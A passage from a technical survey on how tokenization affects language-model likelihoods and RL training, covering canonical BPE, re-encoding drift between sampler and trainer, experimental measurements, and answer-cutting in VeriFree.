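The text is a complete state if the model's behavior depends only on the text so far. Token sequences with the same text then have the same value, which can be shown by working backward from the end of the response. The text is also a complete state if the model writes only canonical tokenizations, because each text then has only one token sequence. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that with pure byte-pair encoding, every prefix of a canonical sequence is also canonical, so each unfinished response also has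 only one token sequence.

Real tokenizers have exceptions, because they first cut the text into chunks using hand-written rules. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes two line breaks as two tokens if a letter follows, but as one token if the text ends there. A canonical response can therefore have a prefix that is not canonical.

### The probability of a text

The probability that a model writes the text u is the sum over all its tokenizations:

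π(u | x) = Σ π(y | x), over all y with text(y) = u

Geh and colleagues draw the tokenizations of a string as a graph. The points are positions in the string, the arrows are tokens, and every path from start to finish is one tokenization. Merging prefixes with the same text turns the tree of prefixes into this graph. Counting the paths is easy. One pass through the graph would be enough to add up their probabilities if each token's probability depended only on its position, but in a language model it depends on the whole path up to that token.

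Geh and colleagues prove that computing the sum is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They also prove that deciding whether any tokenization of a string has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete. In both proofs, choosing how to tokenize a piece of the string corresponds to setting a variable of the formula to true or false.

In practice, the canonical tokenization usually has most of the probability, at least for short texts. For the word "Tokens", Llama 2 gave the canonical tokenization nearly all of the probability, although 52 tokenizations are possible. For longer strings from a question-answering dataset, estimates of the total probability across all tokenizations were never meaningfully higher than the probability of the canonical one. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues,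 2025) reports that much of the remaining probability belongs to sequences close to the canonical one, such as those with a single token split in two.

Sometimes a noncanonical tokenization is more probable than the canonical one. Given the word "tongueless", Google's Gemma model assigns a probability of 0.518 to "tongue" followed by "less" and 0.474 to the canonical version, which splits the word in less natural places. For the string "Hypnopaturist", one noncanonical tokenization has a probability of 0.9948 and the canonical one has 0.0004.

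Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum for longer passages with GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. Using the sum instead of the canonical probability usually improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5 percent. For GPT-2, the improvement was 0.45 percent on Wikipedia but 1.99 percent on transcribed speeches, and for BLOOM on Basque it was 1.31 percent. On Wikipedia, GPT-2 gave about 90 percent of words a canonical probability above 0.999, and only 0.7 percent of words, such as the rare "temnospondyls", a probability below 0.5.

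These small percentages add up over a long text. The Wikipedia figure corresponds to 0.005 bits per character, or 5 bits over 1,000 characters, so the probability summed over all tokenizations is typically about 32 times that of the canonical one. For BLOOM on French, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.7. The canonical tokenization can therefore be by far the most likely one for almost every word and still have a small share of the probability of a whole page.

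### Restricting a model to canonical tokenizations

Vieira and colleagues regard any probability on noncanonical sequences as a mistake, since such sequences never occur in the training text. One remedy is to condition on being canonical. With Z for the probability that the model writes a canonical sequence, the corrected model is

g(y) = π(y) / Z if y is canonical, and 0 otherwise

Canonical sequences keep their relative probabilities, and the model's fit to canonical text improves by exactly −log Z. Sampling from g is simple but can be slow, because it means drawing whole sequences until one is canonical, which takes 1/Z attempts on average.

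A faster method checks each next token, sets its probability to zero if it would make the sequence noncanonical, and rescales the others. Rescaling distorts the relative probabilities of responses. If the permitted tokens at some prefix have a total probability of 0.5, rescaling doubles their probabilities, and every response that passes through this prefix becomes twice as likely relative to the others. Vieira and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with this check built in.

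For Llama 3.1-8B, conditioning lowered the average code length of a held-out string of news text from 161.5 bits to 160.1. The fast method made no visible difference there. On Wikipedia text, conditioning lowered the average from 248.2 bits to 246.8, and the fast method lowered it further, to 245.8. Since the gain from conditioning equals −log Z, a gain of 1.4 bits means Z is roughly 0.38. Well over half of the texts this model writes without a prompt would then contain at least one noncanonical stretch. Geh and colleagues also found that the canonical share falls as a model writes more, and that most of the noncanonical samples were code or text in languages other than English.

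In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient would still be exact despite the distortion from the fast method, as long as the sampler and the trainer both apply the restriction. The restricted model is then a different policy, and the gradient is computed for that policy. Vieira and colleagues tested only how well the models predicted existing text, so it is unknown whether a restriction helps or hurts training.

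### What goes wrong when the trainer re-encodes

Although the evaluator scores the text, training doesn't require the sum over tokenizations. Substituting the sum into the policy gradient for texts gives

∇J = Σ_u R(x, u) ∇π(u | x) = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The last expression is the usual update on the sampled tokens. Averaged over many samples, it includes every tokenization in the right proportion.

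This no longer holds if the trainer receives only the text and encodes it again. Re-encoding replaces "T", "he" with "The", so the trainer raises or lowers the probability of a token that the model did not choose. In the example above, take the average score of 0.77 as the baseline. A sampled "The" then has an average credit of +0.03, and a sampled "T" has −0.27. The derivative with respect to the score z of "The" is 0.1 when the model chose "The" and −0.9 when it chose "T", so the average update is

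0.9 × 0.03 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.27) × (−0.9) = 0.027

and the model learns to prefer "The". After re-encoding, every response seems to start with "The", the derivative is always 0.1, and the average update is

0.1 × (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × (−0.27)) = 0

The model would not learn that one opening is better than the other, because the evidence for it has disappeared from the data.

### How far a change of tokenization moves an update

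Dong and Qin measured the size of this effect in real networks. Starting from one checkpoint, they computed one training update on a batch of eight responses with the tokens as sampled, and another after splitting some of those tokens in two. The texts, scores and advantages were identical. With Δ and Δ′ for the resulting changes in the model's parameters, the distance between the updates is

c = ‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ( ½ (‖Δ‖ + ‖Δ′‖) )

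For comparison, they computed an update on a different batch of eight responses from the same task. Here, D is the average c for split tokens divided by the average c for a different batch. If D is 1, changing the tokenization moves the update as far as changing the data.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to add three-digit numbers, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Splitting one random token per response, or about one in 25, gave D = 0.556. The ratio rose with the share of tokens split in all four models:

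| Model | About 3% of tokens split | About 10% | About a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The Qwen models showed no trend with size. Llama had the lowest ratios, but one model from that family isn't enough to tell whether its vocabulary is the reason.

The ratio also depended on which token was split. It was 0.715 for splitting the earliest possible token in each response and 0.433 for splitting the latest. An early split changes the context for more of the response, but this does not fully explain the gap. When Dong and Qin compared cases with the same share of tokens after the first split, the early, random and late splits still gave different ratios. The tokens at the start and end of a response also differ in content and probability.

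The effect appears with several training methods. Training all the parameters instead of using LoRA lowered the average ratio from 0.764 to 0.511. Using the plain gradient, without the optimizer, lowered the ratio for one random split from 0.556 to 0.426. The updates still differed substantially under each of five training objectives, including versions of GRPO's and GSPO's.

The reference is demanding because two batches of eight responses already give quite different updates, with an average cosine of only 0.308 between them (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A ratio of 0.556 is therefore a large displacement, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model learns less.

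Random displacements would partly cancel over many batches, so Dong and Qin also tested whether displacements from different batches point the same way. Their measure, ρ, is the average dot product of the displacements from two different batches, divided by their average squared length. It is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical displacements. ρ was 0.026 with 3 percent of tokens split, 0.145 with a third of tokens split, and 0.160 with only the earliest token split. For displacements caused by changing the batch, it was about 0.01.

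Even a small alignment matters when many displacements add up. With ‖d‖² for the average squared length, the sum of N displacements has a squared length of

N ‖d‖² (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.145, the shared direction accounts for more than half of this after about 8 batches, and at ρ = 0.026, after about 40. The calculation applies only to batches at one checkpoint. The displacements were also aligned at later checkpoints, with ρ around 0.09, but Dong and Qin did not measure whether the shared direction stays the same during training.

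### Why reweighting cannot remove the effect

Importance ratios correct for a sampler and a trainer that give the same tokens different probabilities. Dong and Qin prove that, in a simple model with separate tables for the two tokenizations, no weight can correct for a sampler and a trainer that split the same text into different tokens.

Their model writes strings of two letters, each a or b. In the coarse tokenization, each of the four strings is one token, and the table has one row, which contains their scores z. In the fine tokenization, each letter is a token, and the table has three rows: one for the first letter, one for the second letter after a, and one for the second letter after b. Both versions start with the same probabilities for the four strings. The model then samples ab, and each version takes a gradient step.

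In the coarse version, the step changes all four scores. With λ for the weight of the step, the score of each unsampled string s falls by λπ(s), so likely strings lose more than unlikely ones. This changes the balance between ba and bb:

change in log( π(ba) / π(bb) ) = λ (π(bb) − π(ba))

In the fine version, the step changes the row for the first letter and the row for what follows a, but not the row for what follows b. The ratio between the probabilities of ba and bb therefore stays the same, whatever the weights.

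The two versions can agree only if λ = 0 or π(ba) = π(bb). If the probabilities differ, λ must be 0, so the coarse version doesn't change. The fine version must not change either, so its weights must also be 0. The argument doesn't depend on how the weights are computed, so it covers importance ratios, clipping and division by length.

The two-token example from earlier sections has the same structure, with A and B as the first token and a right or wrong second token. Suppose the model samples "A, then right" and takes a step with λ = 1. If the table has one score per complete response, the step also raises the accuracy after B from 0.20 to about 0.25, because "B, then wrong" was more likely than "B, then right" and its score therefore falls more. If the table has one row per prefix, the accuracy after B stays at 0.20.

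This is consistent with the earlier result that the basic policy gradient is the same whether the action is a token or a whole response, because that result concerns two descriptions of one network. Here the two versions have different parameters, so training on the same sample changes them differently.

When π(ba) = π(bb), suitable weights can make the two versions agree. But a weighting rule that makes them agree for every starting distribution, and changes smoothly with that distribution, must be zero everywhere. The proof does not extend to a real network, where both tokenizations use the same parameters and a step on one prefix affects all the others. The evidence for networks comes from experiments, in which none of the five objectives removed the difference.

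### How often re-encoding changes the tokens

The experiments above deliberately split from 3 percent to a third of the tokens. Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 responses without such splitting in each of twelve settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. The table gives the percentage of responses whose tokens changed.

| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20 | 4.05 | 5.18 |
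| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Re-encoding changed at most 0.08 percent of the tokens in any setting, because an affected response differed in only 2.6 tokens on average. The smallest share changed in the splitting experiments was nearly 40 times as high. Re-encoding also mostly merged tokens rather than splitting them. Of the 274 stretches that changed, the encoder merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65 (as when H|AVING became HAV|ING), and split tokens in only 8. Merges were too rare to test at comparable doses.

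These rates are much lower than the estimate for Llama writing without a prompt, probably in part because short English solutions to math problems contain few rare words. The sampler also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, and responses stopped at 200 tokens. At a rate of 0.08 percent, about eight tokens would change in a reasoning response of 10,000 tokens, so most responses of that length might be affected.

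### The effect on final accuracy

Dong and Qin also tested whether splitting tokens harms training. They trained pairs of Qwen2.5-0.5B models on GSM8K for 300 updates. Both models in a pair were trained on the same fixed pool of responses in the same order. One was trained on the tokens as sampled (the canonical arm), and the other with a tenth of the tokens split.

The canonical arm had the higher final accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs, which would happen about 3 percent of the time if neither arm had an advantage. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true gain could be zero. Final accuracy is very noisy in this setting. When two runs differed only in the order of the training batches, the difference in their final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

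The preregistered analysis gives a clearer result, a gain of 2.9 points with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. It excludes pairs in which the canonical arm ended below 10 percent accuracy, which removed two pairs, both won by the other arm. Excluding the canonical arm's failures favors that arm, so Dong and Qin give more weight to the result for all 18 pairs.

Training was sensitive to tokenization when a tenth of the tokens changed, which is 125 times the highest share in the audit. The harm at realistic rates is unknown, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it is large for single-turn math. The responses also all came from the initial model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new ones, which might amplify small differences or correct them.

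### Carrying the token numbers through training

Re-encoding the text is simple to avoid in a single-turn task. The sampler passes the token numbers of the prompt and response to the trainer, which uses them directly. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* gives the rule "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". LMSYS (2026) uses the name Token-In-Token-Out for the principle that the trainer evaluates exactly the sequence that the sampler read and wrote.

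The difficulty arose partly because many programs request responses through an interface that used to return only text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option that also returns the exact token numbers of the prompt and the response. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) passes token numbers through its entire training system for the same reason. Keeping the token numbers ensures that the sampler and trainer evaluate the same sequence, though it doesn't remove the numerical mismatch between them.

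Conversations and tool use need more care because the model's earlier output becomes part of the next prompt, and the software may also change its text. Dong and Qin constructed six cases in which a program reformats a conversation after adding a turn, and the shared text stayed the same in only two. The text changed in all nine cases where a program rewrote a tool request in an equivalent form. When the text changes, the two token sequences are no longer tokenizations of the same text, so the measurements above don't apply.

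### Cutting and replacing text

Keeping the sampled tokens is not enough if the training method edits the response. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) introduces VeriFree, which needs no checker. The model writes its reasoning z, the trainer replaces the model's answer with the reference answer a*, and the reward is π(a* | x, z), the probability the model gives to a*. If only one answer string counts as right, this probability equals the expected score from a checker for the same reasoning.

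VeriFree cuts the response just before the closing angle bracket of the tag that marks the start of the answer. Standard vocabularies have no token that joins the last letter of the tag to the bracket, so a token boundary always falls there. If the cut came after the bracket, the encoder might join the bracket to the text that follows, and the last tokens before the cut could then differ between the sampled response and the edited one.

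With Qwen3-1.7B, cutting by text made training unstable and led to lower accuracy than cutting at the token boundary, so a few tokens at a sensitive point can matter in practice, even though they are a tiny share of the response. The resets described earlier need the same care, because the model never passed through a prefix that ends in the middle of a sampled token. The value of that prefix may differ from the values of the prefixes just before and after the token.

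Joining separately written pieces of text can also change their tokens. In a test on GSM8K solutions, Dong and Qin treated each calculator result as text inserted by a tool. Encoding the whole solution at once changed the tokens at 19 of 8,564 boundaries, each time by merging an equals sign with a decimal point or minus sign at the start of the result. Encoding the pieces separately avoids these merges.

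### Grouping responses by meaning

VeriFree's reward also has a problem when different texts express the same answer. Suppose the model, after some reasoning, would write 8/5 with probability 0.5 and 1.6 with probability 0.4. A checker that accepts both gives an expected score of 0.9, but VeriFree's reward is 0.5 if 8/5 is the only reference answer. Accuracy improved slightly when Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the training data.

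Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, go further and group whole responses. They treat a prompt as a bandit problem in which the actions are "reasoning modes", such as the common ways of solving a given math problem. A function φ assigns each response to a mode h, and the probability of a mode is the sum over its responses:

π(h | x) = Σ π(y | x), over all y with φ(y) = h

This replaces an enormous number of possible responses with a handful of actions, which makes it possible to calculate how training proceeds. Let w be the total probability of the wrong modes. A checker accepts some fraction of right answers and some fraction of wrong ones, and J is the first fraction minus the second. For an idealized version of GRPO with many samples and small steps, w changes at the rate

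dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w² (1 − w)² (Σ_i g_i² + Σ_j b_j²)

η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, g_i is the share of right mode i among the right modes, and b_j is the share of wrong mode j among the wrong ones. Everything except J is positive. If J is above 0, wrong answers disappear, and noise in the checker only slows this down. If J is below 0, wrong answers replace the right ones. In experiments that trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code, with artificial errors added to the scores, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

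Rad and colleagues don't explain how to find the modes. They write that their results hold for any "reasonable" choice of φ. The direction in which w moves doesn't depend on that choice, but some of the model's other predictions do. When J is positive, a right mode gains share among the right modes if its share is larger than Σ g_i². Suppose that 40 percent of the right answers use geometry and 60 percent use algebra, split equally between two variants. If algebra is one mode, the threshold is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and algebra takes over. If the variants are separate modes, the threshold is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.34, and geometry takes over.

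As in the two-letter proof, this happens because the analysis gives each mode its own adjustable score. Changing the groups therefore changes the parameters, and the same training data then lead to a different policy. A real network doesn't have a separate score for each mode.

Grouping unfinished responses by meaning would let training pool information from different wordings of the same idea. Numca and Hista, described earlier, are attempts at this.

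A group of prefixes with the same meaning is an exact state only if every prefix in it leads to the same scores with the same probabilities. This may not hold, because the score can depend on more than meaning. For example, 1.6 is wrong if the question asks for a fraction, and a reader may prefer one tone to another. The model may also continue two paraphrases differently, just as it may with two tokenizations of the same text.

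Texts don't divide cleanly into groups by meaning either. A first draft may mean nearly the same as a second, and the second nearly the same as a third, while the first and third clearly differ. Any boundary between groups therefore separates some texts that are almost equivalent. Hista avoids boundaries by giving similar prefixes more weight in an average. It still needs a measure of similarity, and the right measure depends on what the evaluator rewards.
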